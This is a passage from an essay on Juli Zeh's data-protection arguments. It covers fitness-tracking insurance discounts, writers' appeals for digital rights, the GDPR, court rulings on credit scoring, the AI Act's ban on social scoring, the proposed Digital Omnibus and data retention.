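The steering argument also comes from the joint appeal, as reprinted in European Spectator, rather than from a text by Zeh alone. As it stands, the argument does not support the signatories' conclusion that prediction robs people of free will. Predicting what a friend will order in a restaurant does not take away the friend's choice. To steer people, whoever holds the prediction must also be able to change their options, for instance by setting a price.

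### From the wristband to the premium

In late November 2014 the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, reported that the insurance group Generali would be the first large company in Europe to rely on electronic monitoring of its customers' fitness, lifestyle and diet. BioSkop, a German bioethics magazine, relayed the report and explained that sensors measure movement, heartbeat and breathing and send the readings to the wearer's phone, where an app can pass them on.

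In a question to the government, members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, listed other data such an app could collect, including sleep, blood sugar, medication, alcohol and nicotine consumption, mood, the menstrual cycle and pregnancy.

The programme, Generali Vitality, started in Germany on 1 July 2016. *Lifestyle und Fitnessboni* (2016), an article in an insurance trade publication, reports that the programme was voluntary and accompanied policies that pay out if a customer dies or can no longer work. Under Generali's published terms, customers collect points for exercise and medical check-ups and rise from bronze status to platinum. A separate company in the group handles the readings, and the insurer is supposed to learn only the status. German life insurers usually charge more than they expect to need and return the surplus. The insurer can give customers with a higher status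 a larger share of this surplus, which reduces what they pay.

Giovanni Liverani, the head of Generali Deutschland, said that customers who declined for privacy reasons would not be "punished". EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, replied sarcastically that, by Generali's logic, missing benefits that others receive is no disadvantage.

A discount for sharing data can turn into pressure to share it. Suppose that ten customers pay 100 euros each and the insurer needs all 1,000 euros. If the five fittest share their data and get 10 euros off each, but cost the insurer as much as before, the other five have to pay 110 euros each. The fittest of these now has a reason to share too. The group that declines becomes smaller and, on average, less healthy, until refusing looks like a sign of illness, even in someone who is fit and values privacy. NZZ (2016), the Zurich daily, predicted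 the same development at a Swiss health insurer that rewarded customers for their steps, with the credit for sharing data becoming a surcharge for withholding it.

This need not happen if the programme makes customers so much healthier that the savings pay for the rewards. But one disability policy with Vitality already contained a penalty of sorts. If the insurer received no data about a customer's conduct, it distributed the surplus as if that customer had not lived healthily. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice struck down this clause, along with another that left unclear how healthy conduct would affect the customer's share.

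In her 2020 book *Fragen zu Corpus Delicti*, Zeh objected to insurance contributions that depend on fitness, so she had evidently not softened on this point since the novel.

### Compulsion and consent

In 2011 Zeh would have had few objections to Generali's programme. She said then that people who give up their data voluntarily must be strictly distinguished from those who are forced to. She saw only force as a serious interference, and thought it usually came from the state. She considered restrictive data protection on the internet neither desirable nor feasible, and regarded dealings with companies as a matter of consumer protection, like the list of ingredients on food packaging. She said her fellow citizens would one day understand that their data are worth money and belong to them just as visible objects do.

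This is the idea of data property, which her 2014 concept of the data body contradicts. Snowden's disclosures, which came in between, offer an obvious reason for the change, because the intelligence services had obtained data that people had voluntarily given to companies. The distinction between sharing data voluntarily and having it taken still has some value, though. Authors for Peace relied on it when attacking the NSA, contrasting people who choose to put some data where strangers might find it with agencies that can view everything without permission.

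Zeh's arguments do not all apply equally to states and companies. An insurer does not suspect its customers of crimes, although the clause of the disability policy did leave them to prove their good conduct. Her argument about steering fits the insurer better than the census office, since Generali openly wanted to change how people live. In both cases, refusing can cost money. A citizen who refuses to answer the census risks a fine, and a customer who refuses the wristband may pay a higher premium. The customer is still free to choose if the difference is small, but consent means very little if it makes disability cover unaffordable. Even so, it is much easier to look for another insurer than for another state.

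Defenders of such tariffs see them as increasing freedom, as the title of the legal article *Mehr Freiheit wagen im Versicherungsvertragsrecht* ("Daring more freedom in insurance contract law") shows. In their view, careful people can then stop paying for the careless. Klaus Müller, who headed the federation of German consumer organisations, compared the offer to a worm on a hook, attractive to the young and fit but seldom for a whole lifetime. DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, reported that patients did not share such concerns.

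When discussing the linking of official registers, Zeh answered arguments from usefulness by saying that responsible politics can mean leaving something useful undone because it harms human dignity. That is a good reply to a state that wants to combine its files on everyone. It is harder to use against a company whose offer many customers like, especially since Zeh said in the same interview that citizens can be trusted to look after themselves.

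## The legal protection she asked for, and what the law now gives

By 2014 Zeh no longer thought consumer protection was enough for people's dealings with internet companies. In "Wo bleibt der digitale Code Civil?" she called for a general body of law for the digital world, modeled on the French civil code.

### A civil code for data

Before the Code civil took effect in 1804, southern France largely followed Roman law and the north followed various local customs. Afterwards, a single code of 2,281 articles applied to every citizen. According to Deutsch (2024), in *Untervogt, Procurator oder Aftervormund?*, Napoleon was determined to introduce it in all the territories that depended on him, and parts of the Rhineland kept it until 1900.

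In 2014, the lawyer Weichert wrote in *Globaler Kampf um digitale Grundrechte* that Europe already had a nearly complete set of digital fundamental rights, including freedom of assembly online and protection against discrimination by data, but that nobody had codified them systematically. On this view, a code would mainly collect and order the rights that courts had developed piece by piece.

The fundamental rights in a constitution mainly restrain the state, while a civil code governs what private people and companies owe one another. The comparison therefore suits Zeh's case against Google better than her case against the NSA, a secret service that no civil code restrains.

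The code of 1804 is an awkward model in other ways. It required wives to obey their husbands, and it required courts to accept the master's word over the servant's in wage disputes. It also put property at the centre of private law, whereas Zeh's data body is not property. But in 1994 the French added a provision much closer to her idea. It declares the human body inviolable and rules out property rights in the body, its parts and its products.

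Zeh was probably not thinking of particular articles. In her Frankfurt lectures on poetics, published in 2013 as *Treideln*, she argued that politics cannot do without kitsch, meaning simple symbols with a predictable effect. Richter applies this to the slogans on the cardboard boxes that Zeh and her fellow writers carried to the Chancellery. The phrase "Code civil" works in a similar way. With it, Zeh tells newspaper readers at once that the matter is as large as the founding of modern private law, and she leaves the drafting to others.

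### The writers' appeal

The appeal Zeh co-organised in December 2013, "A Stand for Democracy in the Digital Age", is more specific. *to curb massive surveillance* reports 560 signatories from 83 countries. DW's *Writers call for a digital bill of rights* names Margaret Atwood, J. M. Coetzee, Umberto Eco and the singer Björk among them.

The signatories wanted both states and companies to respect three rights. People should be able to decide who may collect, store and process their personal data, and to what extent. They should be able to find out where their data is and what happens to it. They should also be able to have data deleted, though the version published by Writers Against Mass Surveillance limits this to data collected and stored illegally. The signatories wanted the United Nations to put these rights into a binding convention.

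The appeal contains no demand for damages or punishment. Both would follow if data had the same protection as the body, because someone who injures another person in Germany can be sued for compensation and prosecuted.

The first right is ambiguous. In the English text, people are to decide "as democratic citizens", which could mean that each person decides about their own data or that voters decide together through parliament. A parliament could order a census under the second reading, but under the first it would need everyone's consent.

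### The charter of 2016

Zeh also helped initiate the Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which a group of politicians, writers, academics and activists published in several German newspapers in early December 2016. The group included Martin Schulz and Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green politician who had steered the GDPR through the European Parliament. This evidence does not show that Zeh was responsible for any particular clause, but the charter fits her earlier demands because it was meant to bind companies as well as states and gave people affected by an important automated decision the right to have a human review it.

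Lawyers objected mainly to this direct effect on private parties. A state that restricts speech has to justify itself to the speaker, but a company and its users all have rights, and the charter gave judges little guidance on weighing them. The problem was worst in the article on freedom of expression. It banned censorship but required the prevention of "digital agitation", bullying and anything likely to seriously endanger a person's reputation, and it made the operators of online services responsible along with the state. Critics pointed out that true reporting can ruin a politician's reputation. Operators will delete such reports if they are liable for leaving them online but not for removing them.

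The objection is sound, but it applies more to speech than to data. A ban on compiling profiles without permission can bind a company directly without making it judge what people may say. The initiators published a revised version in 2018. The EU's own Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, from December 2022, is not legally binding.

### Boycott, markets or legislation

In the FAZ, Enzensberger published ten rules for resisting without relying on parliaments. He told readers to give up mobile phones and avoid online banking, loyalty cards, internet shopping and anything free of charge. The argument for such a boycott is that it needs no majority, immediately protects whoever joins it and threatens companies' revenue. Enzensberger wrote of the makers of networked toothbrushes and refrigerators that "only bankruptcy will teach them." He recommended postcards for confidential messages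 because machines had trouble reading handwriting, which is no longer true.

Baumann gives the best reply to him in *Datenschutzversagen* ("The failure of data protection"). Avoiding the internet becomes harder as more of life takes place there, and someone who stays away still turns up in friends' contact lists. Encryption can even attract the attention of the intelligence services. Baumann is no more hopeful about educating users, who hardly ever read terms of use or ask companies what they have stored. He compares them with drivers who keep having serious accidents on the same bend, where the moral responsibility at some point passes from the drivers to the highway authority.

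Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* presents an extreme case, in which people who stay away give up far more than a gadget. Oppel (2014) explains in a review that a company like Google has absorbed its rivals with a single real-name profile that serves as password and means of payment. The profile is the identity card, wallet and keys of each user's "digital twin", Zeh's term for a person's bundled online traces.

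Enzensberger conceded that his rules could not solve the political problem. He also told readers not to vote for anyone who tolerated "digital expropriation", so he too relied on parliaments.

According to Richter, Zeh complained in *Treideln* that the responsible citizen was turning into a consumer of politics. This helps explain why she preferred legislation. People boycott as consumers, and a boycott favours those who can do without the product, while a law also protects people who need a phone for work.

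The liberal reply to Schulz and Enzensberger appeared in the FAZ on 6 March 2014. In *LINDNER-Gastbeitrag für die „Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung“*, Lindner (2014), the leader of the Free Democrats, called the advice to throw away one's phone as elegant as it was naive. He thought it would be foolish to give up the convenience, share in social life, innovation and prosperity that networks and data promised. The strongest point in his favour is that many of these gains go to people with little power. A patient with a rare disease can find others who have it, and a small firm can find customers abroad. Google could afford the lawyers to deal with a law that made every use of data difficult, but such a law would also hurt these patients and small firms.

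Lindner supported state regulation of the market. He wanted the GDPR passed and the competition authorities to examine the internet giants. He also wanted Germany to drop the blanket retention of communications data. He feared that statistical correlations would one day decide who gets a job, a mortgage or an insurance policy. He would have disagreed with Zeh about why data should be protected, because for him "our data are our property". He also wanted Europe to build alternatives to the internet giants, as it had built Airbus to compete with Boeing. A legal code cannot create those alternatives, and without them people's rights against a company are worth less.

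### Consent, information and deletion

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, after years of delay that both Lindner and Baumann blamed on the German government. It has applied since May 2018 and is the closest thing to the code Zeh wanted. It also addresses a problem the monthly Blätter raised after Snowden's disclosures, that data cross borders but laws stop at them. A company in California has to obey the GDPR if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

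When a company relies on consent, the consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In July 2023 it ruled that neither the contract between Facebook's owner, Meta, and its users nor Meta's business interest justified using their data for personalised advertising without consent. Meta responded by letting Europeans choose between agreeing and paying a monthly fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for not offering a version that used less data. The law meets the demand for self-determination only partly, since companies may process a great deal of data without asking and may sometimes charge people who refuse consent.

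The law now does more to protect the other two rights in the appeal. People can ask a company or an authority what data it holds on them, where the data came from and who has received them. They can have data erased if the processing was unlawful, if the data are no longer needed, or if they withdraw consent that was the only legal basis for the processing. There are exceptions for free expression, legal claims and records that the law requires. Where the GDPR applies, it meets both demands and goes further than the appeal on deletion. Baumann's objection still stands, because a right changes little when hardly anyone exercises it.

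The GDPR also provides for compensation, and fines can reach four per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about strangers who had collected data on some 533 million Facebook users through a search function. It held that merely losing control of one's data is a harm that deserves compensation, even if the data is not misused and the person does not fear that it will be. This is close to how German courts treat a medical operation performed without consent, but the court suggested that 100 euros in damages might be enough.

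### Scores and automated decisions

The GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. For years credit agencies argued that this rule did not cover them because they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. A German woman tested this argument after her bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had arrived at her score, and the agency described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret.

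On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible account of how a company actually used their data. That case concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract for ten euros a month because of a poor automated rating. A mathematical formula is not a sufficient explanation, and if the company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the customer's interest.

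These rulings partly meet Zeh's demand for protection of the data body, because they apply at the point where a data profile harms the person. They do not prevent anyone from making the prediction, and automated decisions remain lawful if a contract requires them, a statute permits them or the person explicitly agrees.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans a small group of practices even when people have agreed to them. Since February 2025 nobody may use an AI system to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, an office may not use such a score to cut a family's benefits because of how the parents behave on social media. A company that violates the ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or seven per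 cent of its turnover.

The law governing the body limits consent in this way too, and the ban gives Zeh what her comparison calls for, but only in a narrow range of cases. A life insurer that rewards exercise uses the data in a setting related to the one where it was collected, so the ban would probably not affect it unless the penalty for inactivity was excessive. The Act treats AI systems that price life and health insurance as high-risk rather than forbidden, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

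### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. The law would state expressly that developers may rely on their legitimate interests to train and run AI systems on personal data, although people could object without giving reasons. It would also become easier to justify automated decisions on the basis of a contract.

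The Commission wants to reduce companies' paperwork, and one part of its plan would help users by letting them set their tracking preferences once, in the browser, and requiring websites to respect them. This would be more useful than clicking through hundreds of cookie banners. But the new definition and the rule on AI conflict with Zeh's demand. Under the new definition, the same record could belong to a person's data body on one server and fall outside it on another. The AI rule would leave people to find out about a use of their data and object to it, whereas Zeh's comparison with the body would require the developer to ask them first.

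The present rules apply until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt the changes. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged both institutions not to accept the new definition of personal data.

### Data retention and the secret services

The law has done least about the surveillance that provoked the appeal. The GDPR does not cover national security. Europe can, however, stop companies from sending data to countries where the secret services have too much access to it. Safe Harbour allowed transfers to American companies that promised adequate protection. Lindner and Weichert both wanted the EU to reconsider it, and Weichert proposed phasing it out over three or four years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 and its successor in 2020. A third arrangement has been in force since 2023. Germany's Federal Constitutional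 Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the fundamental rights of foreigners abroad, but it did not forbid strategic surveillance altogether.

Data retention requires providers to store records of everyone's communications in case the police need them later. A 2015 German law required them to store details of calls and internet connections for ten weeks and phone locations for four. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that EU law does not allow such storage for the whole population without a specific reason. It made an exception for IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and in 2024 it relaxed the conditions for storing them.

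The German government wants to use this exception. A draft from the Justice Ministry in December 2025 would require providers to keep every customer's IP addresses for three months, so that investigators can find out who used a particular connection. Supporters point out that an IP address is sometimes the only lead in cases of child abuse images, and that the stored list does not show which websites someone visited. The draft is much milder than the 2015 law, but it still conflicts with Zeh's demand because it covers people who are not suspected of anything. By her comparison, it resembles taking a blood sample from everyone and promising to test it only if a crime occurs.

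The UN has not adopted a binding convention on digital rights. Weichert anticipated the main obstacle in 2014, when he noted that the states doing the spying have a say in the UN. Germany and Brazil had obtained a unanimous UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, but it was not binding. In December 2024 the UN did adopt a treaty against cybercrime, which requires governments to give their investigators powers to obtain electronic data.

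The closest match to Zeh's idea is in the Swiss canton of Geneva, where about 94 per cent of voters approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity" in June 2023. It includes protection against the abusive processing of data, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. A canton can do little about Google, but the vote shows that a constitution can include a right to integrity that extends beyond the physical body.

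### What would remain lawful without consent

Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows someone to process personal data. Lawmakers who modelled a data right on physical integrity would have to decide which of the other five to keep. Zeh's comparison suggests the following answers.

| Ground in the GDPR | Example | Nearest rule for the body | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
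| Consent | Newsletter | Agreement to an operation after a talk with the doctor | Yes, but a click would rarely be enough |
| Contract | Address for a delivery | The touching involved in a haircut | Yes, for what the service really needs |
| Legal duty | Employer reports wages to the tax office | Blood test under a statute | Yes, if proportionate |
| Vital interests | Hospital looks up an unconscious patient's allergies | Emergency treatment | Yes |
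| Public task | Census | Measles vaccination required for school | Yes, with a precise statute |
| Legitimate interests | Credit agency records unpaid debts | No general equivalent | Only in cases that a statute names |

The last ground is the problem, because it lets a company process people's data without asking them. The company must have a legitimate interest and need the data for it, and the person's interests must not outweigh its own. The company makes this assessment first, and an authority or court may check it later. No comparable rule exists for the body, so a shop may not take a customer's blood without asking, even if it judges its own interest to be stronger.

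Abolishing the ground altogether would do damage, however, because people who never pay their bills would not agree to let a credit agency record it, and attackers would not agree to let a website log their visits. Baumann suggests borrowing principles from the ethics of war, which also has to protect people whom nobody can ask for consent. Whoever processes data would have to pursue a legitimate purpose, use no more data than necessary and keep the intrusion proportionate. He admits that this risks paternalism but considers that risk small compared with the constant violation of privacy.

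The GDPR already contains versions of these tests, so a code that only repeated them would change little. To match Zeh's comparison, parliament, instead of the company, would also have to decide which interests justify acting without consent. Parliament could then allow records of unpaid debts and refuse advertising profiles, but the law would adapt more slowly. A start-up with a harmless new use for data would have to ask every user for consent or wait for an amendment, which is the kind of obstacle Lindner wanted to avoid.
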